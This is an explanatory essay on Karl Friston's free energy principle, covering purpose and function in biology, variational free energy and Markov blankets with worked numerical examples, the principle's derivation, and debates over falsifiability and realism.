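# The free energy principle and what it says about function, goals and self-organisation

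## The questions about purpose, and the ideas needed to follow them

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed it from the mid-2000s onwards, at first only for the brain. According to the principle, one can describe such a thing as if it were inferring the causes of whatever affects it. Variational free energy is a score for that inference, and the thing behaves as if to keep the score low.

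The free energy principle interests philosophers because of a much older puzzle about purpose. People naturally say that a heart is for pumping blood and that a bacterium seeks sugar, yet the equations of physics relate forces, energies and probabilities and have no term for purpose. Biology falls somewhere in between. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025), biologists largely leave planning and intention out of their causal explanations but still speak of purposes, functions and goals.

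Most writers on the subject think biologists can't simply stop talking about purpose, because such talk has real explanatory value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). But the biologist Ernst Mayr gave four reasons to be suspicious of it. It seems to require a special life-force, and it seems to let a future outcome cause a present trait. For both of these reasons, it conflicts with mechanistic explanation. It also attributes minds to things that have none.

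The classic answers differ over where purpose comes from. Plato attributed it to a divine craftsman who made living things to a pattern. Aristotle placed it inside the organism, and held that an embryo develops towards an adult form because of a principle of change within the embryo. Kant thought that we cannot help seeing organisms as purposive, but that the purpose is only apparent, a product of our limited faculties. Most recent writers want to do without the craftsman, which leaves a choice between something like Aristotle's view, that the purpose is in the organism, and something like Kant's, that it is in our description of the organism.

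### Function, goal and self-organisation

That question takes a different form for each of three notions that are easy to run together.

A function belongs to a part. The heart's function is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful, but nobody thinks that thumping is what a heart is for. And a diseased heart that pumps badly still seems to have pumping as its function, which is why we call it diseased. Physics describes the pumping and the thumping with perfect impartiality. So either some further fact about hearts singles out the pumping, or the interests of physiologists do. (Philosophers have several candidates for the further fact, and they get a section of their own below.)

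A goal belongs to behaviour. A bacterium in a sugar solution tends to swim towards the higher concentration, and it changes course if the sugar moves. It seeks sugar without being part of anything, unlike a heart valve, which has a function but seeks nothing. But a marble released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom. The bacterium may have something that the marble lacks, or "seeks" may just be a convenient word for a more complicated process of the same kind.

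Self-organisation is the rise of order out of local interactions, without anyone arranging it. For example, a thin layer of oil heated from below can break up into a regular pattern of rolling cells. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, uses these convection cells to illustrate a stable pattern that lasts only because energy keeps passing through it. The "self" in self-organisation is harder to pin down. An observer can draw a boundary around a single cell, but it is unclear whether that boundary is in the oil or only in the observer's description. This matters for function and goals too, since a part can only have a function within a system, and a goal has to belong to something. Friston's later work starts with the question of what makes something a distinct thing.

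### Surprisal, belief and free energy

A probability distribution assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state a system could be in, and the numbers add up to 1. If we watch the system for long enough, we can often read a state's number as the share of time the system spends in that state.

The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A state that is certain has a surprisal of 0, a state with probability one half has 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-hundred state has 4.6. A stone's states have surprisal as much as a person's do, so it is different from the feeling of surprise. A state's surprisal depends on the probability distribution it is measured against. *The free-energy principle* (Friston, 2010) gives the example of being out of water, which is very improbable for a fish but normal for most other animals. The long-run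 average of surprisal is entropy, which measures how widely a system spreads over its possible states.

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. Suppose the hidden cause is the weather, which is hot with probability 0.2 and mild with probability 0.8. These starting probabilities are the prior. The observation is a signal from the skin, either warm or cool. The signal is warm with probability 0.9 in hot weather and 0.1 in mild weather. Now a warm signal arrives.

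| Weather | Prior | Chance of a warm signal | Prior × chance | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Mild | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.26 | 1 |

Bayesian updating multiplies each cause's prior probability by the probability of the observation given that cause, then divides each product by their total. The results are the posterior probabilities of the causes given the observation. Although a warm signal is nine times likelier in hot weather, the posterior for "hot" is only 0.69 because hot weather is rare. The total, 0.26, is the overall probability of a warm signal, so the signal's surprisal is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats.

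The sum is easy with two causes, but with many causes that combine in many ways, it may have far too many terms to add up, and the posterior can't be calculated without the total. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe how one chooses a trial distribution, measures its error, and adjusts the distribution until the error stops falling. The literature calls the trial distribution a "belief", but the calculation doesn't require anyone to believe anything.

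The natural measure of error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a belief q and a posterior p, it is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all causes. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the belief is 50/50 between hot and mild, its divergence from the exact posterior is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.69) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.31), or about 0.08 nats. But this calculation uses the posterior, which was supposed to be unavailable.

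Variational free energy avoids the problem by putting the undivided products in place of the posterior:

F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.18) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.08) = 1.43 nats

The formula for free energy doesn't include the total probability of the observation, yet its value equals the surprisal plus the divergence, 1.35 + 0.08. This equality holds for any belief and any model. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal, and lowering it by changing the belief must bring the belief closer to the exact posterior.

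Free energy is also the sum of complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy, which measures how poorly the belief fits the signal.

| Belief in "hot" | Distance from prior | Misfit with signal | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the prior) | 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.69 (exact) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 0 |

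If the belief stays at the prior, the value in the second column is zero and the value in the third is large. The exact posterior gives the lowest sum of the two.

Changing the belief cannot bring free energy below 1.35, because that is the surprisal of the signal itself. Going lower requires a different signal. If the creature moves into the shade and its skin signals "cool", an observation with probability 0.74, the surprisal drops to 0.30. On Friston's account, a creature can reduce free energy through perception, which changes the belief, or through action, which changes the input. Together these are called active inference. The model's probabilities began as a record of the usual weather, but now they mark some signals as ones to bring about. Much of the later argument about goals concerns whether that step is justified.

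Another question is what it means to say that a creature does any of this. Gottwald and Braun distinguish two readings of such models. The steps of the calculation may represent what the agent is really doing as it reasons, or they may only be a tool for arriving at a description of how it behaves. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so we cannot use it to decide between them.

### Two quantities called free energy

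Variational free energy measures how badly a belief fits a model and an observation. It is different from thermodynamic free energy, which Hermann von Helmholtz formulated in the nineteenth century as the part of a system's energy that can do work at constant temperature and volume. His formula is F = E − TS, energy minus temperature times entropy. If all the molecules in a box of gas move to the left, they can drive a turbine; if the same energy takes the form of random jostling, some of it can't be used that way. Gottwald and Braun explain that the two quantities share a name mainly because they have the same mathematical form, an average energy minus an entropy. In the weather example, the "energy" is the average of −ln 0.18 and −ln 0.08, which is 2.12 nats, and the entropy of the even belief is 0.69 nats. The difference is again 1.43 nats, which is not an amount of physical energy. An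 animal that shivers may lower its variational free energy by using up thermodynamic free energy. Helmholtz was also an early advocate of the idea that perceivers match their sensations against internal models, but he never connected this with his work on energy.

### Markov blankets

The remaining tool, the Markov blanket, concerns boundaries. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for use with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the diagram uninformative about it.

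A chain of three variables illustrates the idea: weather → skin signal → sweating. Suppose sweating has probability 0.8 when the signal is warm and 0.1 when it is cool. The weather then helps predict sweating, which has probability 0.73 on a hot day and 0.17 on a mild one. But once we know the signal is warm, also knowing the weather doesn't improve the prediction, because the probability of sweating is 0.8 either way. The skin signal is the Markov blanket of sweating. It makes sweating and weather conditionally independent, meaning independent once the signal is known.

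In larger networks, the blanket consists of a variable's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and the other parents of its children. To see why the last group is included, we can add fever to the diagram as a second cause of a warm signal. If someone's skin is warm, learning that they have a fever makes hot weather less likely, because the fever already explains the warmth. Fever therefore gives information about the weather even when the signal is known, so it must be in the weather's blanket.

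Pearl's definition of a blanket concerns which variables inform us about which others, once somebody has chosen the variables. A blanket need not be a physical wall. It is also not unique, because adding variables to a blanket yields another blanket, though Millidge points out that writers on the free energy principle usually mean the smallest one. Friston's innovation was to apply the idea to bodies. In Millidge's example of a bacterium, the contents of the cell are the internal states, the surroundings are the external states, and the blanket between them includes the membrane and the whip-like flagella. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside acts on directly, and active states, through which the inside acts on the outside. One of the main points in dispute is whether a statistical notion can support this physical interpretation.

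### From the cortex to every "thing"

Scientists were trying to explain purpose mechanically decades before Friston. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued with two colleagues that goal-directed behaviour is nothing more than "purpose controlled by feed-back", as when a device uses its own errors to correct its course. W. Ross Ashby, another founder of cybernetics, later argued with Roger Conant that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Millidge treats the free energy principle as a mathematical generalisation of their claim.

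Friston began with a more modest theory. *A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) proposed that the sensory brain infers the causes of its input, with higher cortical areas sending predictions down and lower areas sending prediction errors up. The theory included claims that anatomists and physiologists could check, for instance that connections between areas run in both directions and that the response to a stimulus weakens as the brain learns to predict it. The paper described the quantity that the brain minimises as free energy "as defined in statistical physics", which probably made it harder for readers to distinguish the two kinds of free energy.

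By 2010 the theory of the cortex had become a candidate theory of the whole brain, covering action and learning as well as perception, and its argument was more general. An organism survives only in a small range of states, so it must keep its long-run average surprisal low. It cannot calculate surprisal directly, but it can keep an upper bound on it low, and *The free-energy principle* identifies that bound as free energy.

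Friston (2013) conceded in *Life as we know it* that this argument was somewhat tautological, since whatever fails to minimise free energy does not last, and so whatever lasts must minimise it. He therefore reversed the argument, claiming that any system that exists and has a Markov blanket "will appear to minimize free energy", and that lifelike behaviour is therefore almost inevitable wherever parts interact over short distances. At this stage, a cell could have a Markov blanket because its surface persists, but a candle flame still could not, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once.

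The last step extended the principle beyond living things. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) offered what Friston jokingly called a theory of every "thing", where a thing is anything one can separate statistically from everything else. Things are made of smaller things, each with its own blanket, and those are made of still smaller things in the same way. The same mathematics is meant to cover particles, planets and people.

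Each widening of the theory's scope has changed what could count as evidence. Finding that the cortex is wired differently than the 2005 theory predicts would count against that theory, but it is much harder to say what observation would count against a theory of every thing. Millidge, who has built working models inspired by the principle, is clear that those models must be judged on their own empirical record, whether or not the general mathematics holds. Conversely, a successful experiment on prediction errors in the visual cortex supports a theory of the visual cortex, but the claim about everything that persists still has to be settled by argument.

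## How the principle is derived, and what the derivation establishes

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) derives the claim about every "thing" in a few steps from standard statistical physics, shortening the long derivation that Friston gave in 2019. Friston and colleagues assume that a thing exists and ask what it must then do, whereas biologists often ask what a thing must do in order to exist. The argument therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a thing, and several of the steps serve only to define one.

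### Random motion and the steady state

The starting point is an equation for how a system changes from moment to moment:

ẋ = f(x) + ω

The "system" is the thing together with its surroundings, and x lists the values of all their variables. The dot stands for a rate of change. The flow, f(x), is the part of the motion that depends on the present state, and ω is random jostling. The jostling has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance 2Γ, so a larger Γ means stronger jostling. Physicists call this a Langevin equation, and Friston and colleagues chose it because quantum, statistical and classical mechanics can be derived from it. It already assumes that f doesn't change with time, and that the jostling is so fast compared with the states that its value at one moment gives no information about its value at the next.

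Nobody can predict a single run of such a system. But the Fokker-Planck equation gives the probability p of finding it in each state as time passes:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(Γ∇p − f p)

The Γ term spreads probability out, as ink spreads through water, and the f term carries it along. If the two balance, the system has a steady-state density, meaning that p stops changing even though the system keeps moving. Friston and colleagues need this density because they define a thing by conditional independence, which is a property of a probability distribution. If the distribution kept changing, a thing defined this way might exist for only an instant.

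A steady state allows us to rewrite the flow in terms of surprisal, J(x) = −ln p(x):

f = −Γ∇J + Q∇J − Λ

∇J is the slope of surprisal, which points in the direction of steepest rise, so −Γ∇J carries the system downhill towards more probable states. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its signs, so Q∇J runs at right angles to the slope and circulates the system among states of equal probability. This circulation makes the steady state a *nonequilibrium* one, and without it a film of the system would look statistically the same forwards and backwards. The correction term Λ disappears if Q is the same everywhere.

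A simple case shows how little this rewriting adds. Suppose a spring pulls a bead towards zero through syrup, so that the bead's flow is −x, and let Γ be 1. The bead's position settles into a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, whose surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant. The slope of x²/2 is x, so −Γ∇J is −x, which is the flow we started with. The bead does descend its surprisal, but we worked out the surprisal from the flow, and "descending surprisal" only means that the bead tends to go back to where it usually is.

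### Inside, outside and the states between

Nothing so far separates a thing from its surroundings. Friston and colleagues introduce the separation by restricting which variables may influence which.

| States | Their flow may depend on |
|---|---|
| External (η) | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active |
| Active (a) | sensory, active, internal |
| Internal (μ) | sensory, active, internal |

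The inside and the outside never influence each other directly, an arrangement called sparse coupling. Friston and colleagues suggest that in a single cell, the sensory states are the membrane and the active states are the protein filaments just beneath it, which push the cell into shape. The labels "sensory" and "active" describe only which states influence which, so a sensory state need not belong to a sense organ.

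A Markov blanket concerns information, so a pattern of influence is not enough to establish one. Two variables are independent given all the others if surprisal contains no term that ties them together, so that its slope with respect to one doesn't depend on the value of the other. Substituting the rewritten flow into the equations turns each influence between two variables into a sum of terms, some involving Q and some involving these ties. The terms could cancel, making the influence zero even though the variables might still be statistically dependent. Friston and colleagues exclude this by defining sparse coupling as the case where every term is zero separately. The absence of direct influence then implies a blanket, but without this definition the inference can fail. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) state that a lack of reciprocal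 influence leads to conditional independence in some cases but not all.

### An example with three Gaussian variables

The remaining steps are easier to follow with numbers. Let the external state η, the blanket state b and the internal state μ be single quantities that fluctuate around zero, with a joint Gaussian distribution. The precision matrix describes the whole distribution:

| | η | b | μ |
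|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| μ | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Its inverse is the covariance matrix:

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| μ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The inside (μ) and the outside (η) have a covariance of 0.25, so when one is high the other tends to be high too. But the zeros in the corners of the precision matrix mean that surprisal has no term linking η and μ, so the two are independent once we know b. We can check this by calculating the part of their covariance that runs through b, which is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.25, the whole covariance.

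The mean of η given b is its covariance with b, divided by the variance of b and multiplied by b. Here that is b/2, so when b is 2 the mean is 1. The variance of η given b is 0.5. The mean of μ given b is also b/2, for the same reason, so the expected internal state equals the expected external state for every blanket state. The function that maps the expected internal state to the expected external state is called the synchronisation map, written σ. In this example it leaves the number unchanged, but with a different matrix it might triple the number or reverse its sign.

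A map from expected internal states to expected external states doesn't always exist. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. For example, many patterns of light on the retina may produce the same activity in the visual cortex. The map can still exist if those patterns all come from the same scene, but if they come from different scenes, no function of the cortical activity could recover which scene it was.

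Da Costa and colleagues then let each internal state encode a belief about the outside: a Gaussian whose mean is σ(μ) and whose variance equals that of the exact posterior. If b is 2 and μ is 1, the encoded belief has mean 1 and variance 0.5, which is exactly what Bayesian updating on b would give. If μ happens to be 0.3, the belief is too low, and its divergence from the posterior is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49 nats. For this example the free energy works out as

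F = b²/2 + 2(μ − b/2)² + 1.49

and for any given b it is lowest when μ is b/2. The expected internal state therefore minimises free energy.

b/2 is only the expected internal state. An actual internal state strays from it with a standard deviation of about 0.71, which is large compared with the quantity it is supposed to track. Someone who could read only μ would do best to guess μ/3 for the external state (0.25 divided by 0.75 is one third), but the encoded belief is centred on μ. So the belief that the map assigns to an internal state differs from what a statistician would infer from that state, and the two shouldn't be confused when the literature describes the inside as "representing" the outside.

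The example is also symmetric. Swapping η and μ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the outside "infers" the inside as well as the inside infers the outside. This mutual inference doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that one could exchange the labels throughout the derivation and describe external states as tracking internal ones. On this account, a bacterium and its pond hold beliefs about each other. Attributing beliefs to the bacterium alone therefore requires an argument beyond the derivation.

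The example does not divide the blanket into sensory and active states, so nothing in it acts. It also specifies no dynamics, and very different dynamics can produce the same matrix. In the simplest case, with Γ equal to ½, the internal state has a flow of −μ + b/2 and the external state a flow of −η + b/2, and neither influences the other directly. Adding circulation can introduce a 2η term into the internal flow and a −2μ term into the external flow. The internal and external states then influence each other directly and strongly, but every number in both tables stays the same. Da Costa and colleagues give a case of this kind to show that a blanket in the steady-state density does not rule out direct influence across it.

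### Where inference enters

For the full four-way partition, Friston and colleagues make the decisive move by definition. Given the sensory states, there is a most likely internal state, and there is also a conditional density over external states. They "stipulatively define" the belief encoded by the most likely internal state as that conditional density:

q(η) = p(η | s)

Since free energy is surprisal plus divergence, and the definition makes the divergence zero, free energy is equal to the surprisal of the thing's own states:

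F(s, a, μ) = J(s, a, μ)

We can therefore write F in place of J in the flow of the active and internal states:

ȧ = (Q − Γ)∇F + …
μ̇ = (Q − Γ)∇F + …

Each line uses the slope of F in its own variables and its own blocks of Q and Γ, and the dots stand for cross-terms and corrections. Neither flow depends on the external states. On the inferential reading, the internal flow is perception and the active flow is action. Statisticians measure the evidence for a model by the probability it gives to the data. If we treat the steady-state density as a model, a thing that moves towards its own probable states is gathering evidence for that model, which is what "self-evidencing" means.

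Replacing J with F did not change the system. It was already descending surprisal, for the same reason as the bead, and the definition associated a belief with that descent. In the weather example, by contrast, free energy fell because the divergence fell. Friston and colleagues themselves point out that the divergence contributes nothing in their equations, and they ask whether the talk of inference is then "just teleological window-dressing".

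Their answer involves Bayesian filters, which engineers use to track a moving target from noisy signals. A filter for an aircraft predicts the aircraft's next position and corrects the prediction with the latest radar reading. If one treats position, velocity, acceleration and so on as separate variables, the equation for the most likely internal path has the same form as the filter, with a prediction and a correction that descends free energy. Friston and colleagues take this match to go beyond "as if" arguments.

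It seems to me more accurate to treat this as a resemblance in form.

The same group's companion paper, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), concedes in a footnote that the correction is zero all along the most likely path, so including it is "tautologically equivalent" to leaving it out. The term is included to give the equation the form of a filter. An engineer's filter is called a filter because of how it corrects its errors, and whether a given system recovers from errors in the same way has to be established separately.

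The inferential description has more content in the 2021 version, because an internal state that strays from its expected value has a nonzero divergence that can shrink. Da Costa and colleagues simulated systems that had just received an improbable input and found that free energy then fell almost steadily on average. But it can rise for a while if circulation is strong, and it can oscillate forever in a system without random fluctuations. Once the system has settled, average free energy stays constant, since the fluctuations raise it as fast as the flow lowers it. "Minimising free energy" therefore describes recovery from disturbance.

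### The conditions, and the version based on paths

The derivation needs all of the conditions in the middle column below. A later version, in the right-hand column, needs a somewhat different set.

| | States at a steady state | Paths over an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Fixed flow and fast jostling without memory | Flow fixed over the interval, with smooth Gaussian jostling |
| Long-run behaviour | Steady-state density | No requirement |
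| Influence | None directly between inside and outside, and no cancelling terms | None directly between inside and outside |
| Jostling | Independent for the four kinds of state | Independent for the four kinds of state |
| Encoding | The most likely internal state determines the density over external states | Each blanket path has its own most likely internal path |

Friston and colleagues also note that the principle applies straightforwardly only to things with more internal states and more active states than sensory states. They conclude that it applies to large things with a non-trivial interior. The requirement on active states looks demanding, because an eye has millions of receptors and only a few muscles to move it, though the count depends on which variables one chooses.

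The steady state is the hardest condition to reconcile with biology, because an embryo or an ageing animal doesn't have a constant distribution over its states, except perhaps over short periods. Friston and colleagues avoid this problem in the companion paper by assigning probabilities to paths instead, where a path is the whole course of a variable over some interval. The surprisal of a path is its action, and the path of least action is the one the system follows when there are no random fluctuations.

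Suppose we know where everything started and the entire path of the blanket. The internal flow depends only on blanket and internal states, so the only remaining uncertainty about the internal path comes from random fluctuations in the internal states. The external path is independent of those fluctuations, so the internal and external paths are independent given the blanket path and the starting point. This argument doesn't use a steady state, and it is simpler than the one it replaces.

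The rest of the derivation proceeds as before. Friston and colleagues define the belief encoded by the most likely internal path as the conditional density over external paths, and free energy equals surprisal. They describe the proof as "straightforward by construction". Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, now considers a blanket over paths the proper way to define a thing's boundary. Large, nonlinear systems with such a blanket are conjectured to have a blanket over states too, but Da Costa reports only partial demonstrations. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) also uses the path version, presenting the principle as the claim that self-organising systems follow a path of least surprisal.

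Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that the path version, which drops the steady state, is more general but leaves open the specific form of the flow. The split of the flow into descent and circulation depended on the steady state, so the path version loses it. The treatment of random fluctuations is also approximate, since the equations are exact only for linear flows and otherwise hold only for short times. Da Costa thinks that fluctuations without memory suit molecules but not larger biological systems, where the fluctuations come from other processes with their own rhythms. However, Da Costa also describes the existing treatment of smoother fluctuations as less rigorous.

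Both versions concern what is most likely. An actual thing follows the path of least action only if random fluctuations in its own states are negligible. Friston and colleagues call such things precise particles, and they expect large things to qualify because the fluctuations average out over many small parts.

### The comparison with least action, and falsifiability

The word "action" comes from mechanics, and defenders of the free energy principle often compare it with the principle of least (strictly, stationary) action. Ramstead and colleagues place the comparison within a three-level scheme. Kepler's ellipses describe how the planets move. Newton's laws of motion explain why the orbits have that shape. Physicists can derive Newton's second law from the principle of stationary action.

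For a thrown ball, the action is the difference between kinetic energy and potential energy, V, added up along the path:

S = ∫ (½mv² − V) dt

The ball takes the path for which slight changes make no difference to S, to a first approximation. Some calculus turns this condition into Newton's second law, in which mass times acceleration equals minus the slope of V. If V increases in proportion to height, the path is a parabola. If V is the energy of a spring, the ball oscillates. The principle doesn't determine which V is correct for a given object. If a ball failed to follow a parabola, physicists would keep the principle and look for a force they had left out, such as air resistance.

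Friston and colleagues likewise write that the free energy principle is "not a falsifiable theory about the way 'things' behave" but a general description of things defined in a particular way. As a mathematical statement it is unfalsifiable, though they allow that it may be falsifiable in so far as its postulates refer to a specific class of empirical phenomena. They also doubt that the description is useful in itself, just as the principle of least action doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball. It is useful for building models, and someone who commits to a specific generative model for a specific creature has a theory that experiments can refute.

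In one of their simulations, an arm produces something like handwriting by descending free energy. In its generative model, a series of points attract the finger one after another, in a sequence that follows the equations for predator and prey populations. These points exist only in the model, and the arm itself has joints that obey Newton's laws. The arm writes because its active states reduce the mismatch between the movements the model predicts and the movements the arm senses. With a different generative model, the same principle would produce different behaviour.

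The simulation also differs from the derivation in its generative model. In the derivation, the model is the system's own steady-state density, so it is true of the system by construction. In the simulation, the modellers chose the arm's model, and it is false of the arm's surroundings. A successful simulation is therefore good evidence that such a model can produce writing, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, which didn't need confirming, or show that people's arms work like this.

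Friston and colleagues, crediting Millidge, suggest that Noether's theorem may be an even better comparison than least action. According to the theorem, a continuous symmetry in a physical system implies a conserved quantity. No experiment could refute the theorem, but a physicist can discover that a particular system lacks the symmetry. This comparison seems better because it draws attention to the conditions a system must meet for the principle to apply. The comparison with least action can also overstate what the free energy principle achieves. Physicists need only a small stock of energy functions, each of which covers an enormous range of objects, and Ramstead and colleagues call the conformity of physical systems to such principles a striking empirical fact. Modellers using the free energy principle, by contrast, have to supply a generative model for each kind of behaviour, and when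 the model fits, this is mostly due to the model rather than the principle.

If a system meets the conditions, its expected internal states vary systematically with its expected external states, and one can correctly describe the most likely course of its internal and active states as a descent on free energy. This result holds whatever the system is made of, but for some systems it is uninformative. Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle applies to simple linear systems but that applying it to them reveals nothing interesting, and the three-variable example is one of these systems.

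The derivation doesn't identify a mechanism. In the example, the same beliefs were consistent with at least two mechanisms, one with direct influence across the blanket and one without. Descent on free energy also doesn't imply that anything inside the system calculates free energy, any more than a ball calculates its action. In the companion paper, Friston and colleagues write only that it "looks as if" internal dynamics infer external paths, because nobody can observe the internal states behind a blanket.

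It also doesn't follow that a thing keeps itself in a narrow range of states. Friston's 2010 argument began from the observation that organisms do so, and readers have often taken the principle to explain how life resists disorder, a claim Friston and colleagues call "disingenuous". Their derivation works equally well for things whose states are widely spread and things whose states are not, or, as they put it, for candle flames and concierges. To get from the first kind to the second, they add the assumption that jostling is negligible, and with it a further quantity, expected free energy, which a later section discusses in connection with goals.

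Finally, the derivation can't establish that a cell, a brain or a flame meets the conditions. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) treats the blanket as necessary but not sufficient for the inferential reading, and tests for it separately in a simulated chemical system. The section on real systems covers the results of such tests.

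## The case for reading the principle as a description of real things

The mathematics lets us describe any system that meets the conditions as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states. Whether the system actually makes inferences is a separate question, part of an old debate about what scientific theories are for. Scientific realists hold that science can reasonably aim at true, or approximately true, descriptions of the world, including the parts nobody can observe. Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for predicting and organising observations. Realists about the free energy principle think we can learn something from it about cells and brains, but they disagree a good deal about what.

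### What Friston means by "as if"

Friston uses the phrase "as if" throughout his work. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, he uses it to mean that the activity of neurons is mathematically equivalent to inference under a generative model. This is a stronger meaning than the disclaimer it can sound like, though people can interpret the equivalence in more than one way.

Friston was responding to *The Idealized Mind* (2025), in which the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that scientists can describe the brain as a probabilistic reasoner only by idealising it, that is, by describing it as simpler than it is. Friston answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the principle idealises in this way. An astronomer can treat the Moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, but someone who wants to land there needs to know about its craters. Friston holds that the sphere involves no approximation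 at the astronomer's scale, and that inference likewise describes neurons exactly at the scale of whole populations of cells.

The Moon is an imperfect example, because tides move it almost four centimetres further from the Earth each year, which wouldn't happen if both bodies were rigid spheres. But the description of neurons is exact by definition if populations of neurons have a Markov blanket, because the derivation defines the encoded belief as the conditional density over external states. Whether they have one is an empirical matter. Friston also acknowledges in a footnote that physicists introduce approximations when they simplify the equations further. Three standard simplifications, one of which treats beliefs as Gaussian, turn the general account into predictive coding, the kind of theory that Friston proposed for the cortex in 2005.

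This argument commits Friston to less realism than the word "exactly" suggests. The dynamics are real and can be correctly described as inference, but they can also be correctly described using only probabilities and flows. Friston writes that the equivalence "licences" a teleological interpretation of the brain, which means that the mathematics permits reading purpose into the activity of neurons but doesn't require it.

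Kirchhoff doubts that the free energy principle holds exactly for real things. *Response to Karl Friston* compares it with Galileo's law of equal heights, which says that a ball that rolls down one slope will climb another to the height it started from. Real balls fall short because of friction, so the law is valid only in an idealised model. Kirchhoff thinks the same is true of the principle, but doesn't think this discredits it.

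### The scientist's model and the system's model

Some critics accuse Friston and his collaborators of confusing the map with the territory. They say the bacterium's "belief" is part of the scientist's equations, and the theorists have mistakenly put it inside the bacterium. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) replies that the mathematics contains two distinct models.

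The generative model is the joint density over external, blanket and internal states. Scientists use it to describe how these states depend on one another, and nothing in the bacterium needs to encode it. The recognition model is the belief about external states that the internal state encodes. In the example with three Gaussian variables, the precision matrix specifies the generative model, and the recognition model is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 0.5. The matrix is a scientist's description, but if it is accurate, the covariance it implies between internal and external states is a real property of the system. The principle therefore describes real internal states that behave as if they represent external ones.

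Tree rings are another example. A botanist who writes that the width of a tree's rings varies with past rainfall is describing a record of rainfall in the tree itself, and isn't confusing that record with the notes about it.

This answers the charge of simple confusion, but relies on a very thin notion of representation. For Ramstead and colleagues, one system represents another if its state can serve as an estimate of the other's state, and they admit that having a model in this sense is "very trivial". They don't need to assume that anything literally performs inference, so a critic can deny that bacteria have beliefs in any richer sense without contradicting them.

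Others defend more literal versions, one of which relies on a general test for whether a physical process implements a computation. We can let the system run and interpret its final state as a result, or interpret its initial state and do the calculation on paper. If both methods always give the same answer, the process implements the computation. But with enough freedom to choose the interpretation, almost any process would pass, so a defender of literal inference also has to say which interpretations are legitimate.

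Ramstead and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that the principle provides the best possible model of a physical system. Their argument relies on maximum entropy, a rule for assigning probabilities when information is incomplete. The rule selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know, because any other choice would build in information we don't have. If we know only that a die's long-run average is 3.5, the rule gives each face a probability of one sixth. If we know only that the average is 4.5, the probabilities rise from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six.

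Variational free energy is an average "energy" minus an entropy, so minimising it makes the belief as spread out as possible, subject to a penalty for placing probability on unlikely causes. This is a maximum entropy problem with its sign reversed. Ramstead and colleagues argue that a thing that models its surroundings optimally will use maximum entropy, and that a scientist modelling the thing should do the same. The free energy principle describes the surroundings from the thing's point of view, while maximum entropy describes the thing from outside, and each description can be converted into the other.

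But a model that is optimal given what we know can still be badly wrong. A die that lands only on fours and fives, equally often, also has an average of 4.5, and maximum entropy would give it a 35% chance of landing on six. Ramstead and colleagues accept that a poor choice of generative model produces a poor model. Their assumption that things model their surroundings optimally also needs more support than they give it. They suggest that a theorem that optimal Bayesian agents exist might justify it, but the theorem doesn't show that a bacterium is such an agent.

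Ramstead and colleagues accept that scientists sometimes confuse map and territory by mistaking their own recognition model for the true generative model. They compare this mistake to having a hallucination. By this standard, the mathematics can't show that any particular model avoids the mistake, because someone has to find out whether the model is true of its target.

### Idealised models that are still about something

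Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, defend realism without claiming that models are exact. According to them, instrumentalists argue that realism is false because it requires models to be literally true, and models distort the systems they represent. They deny that realism requires literal truth, and call the inference that assumes it does the "literalist fallacy".

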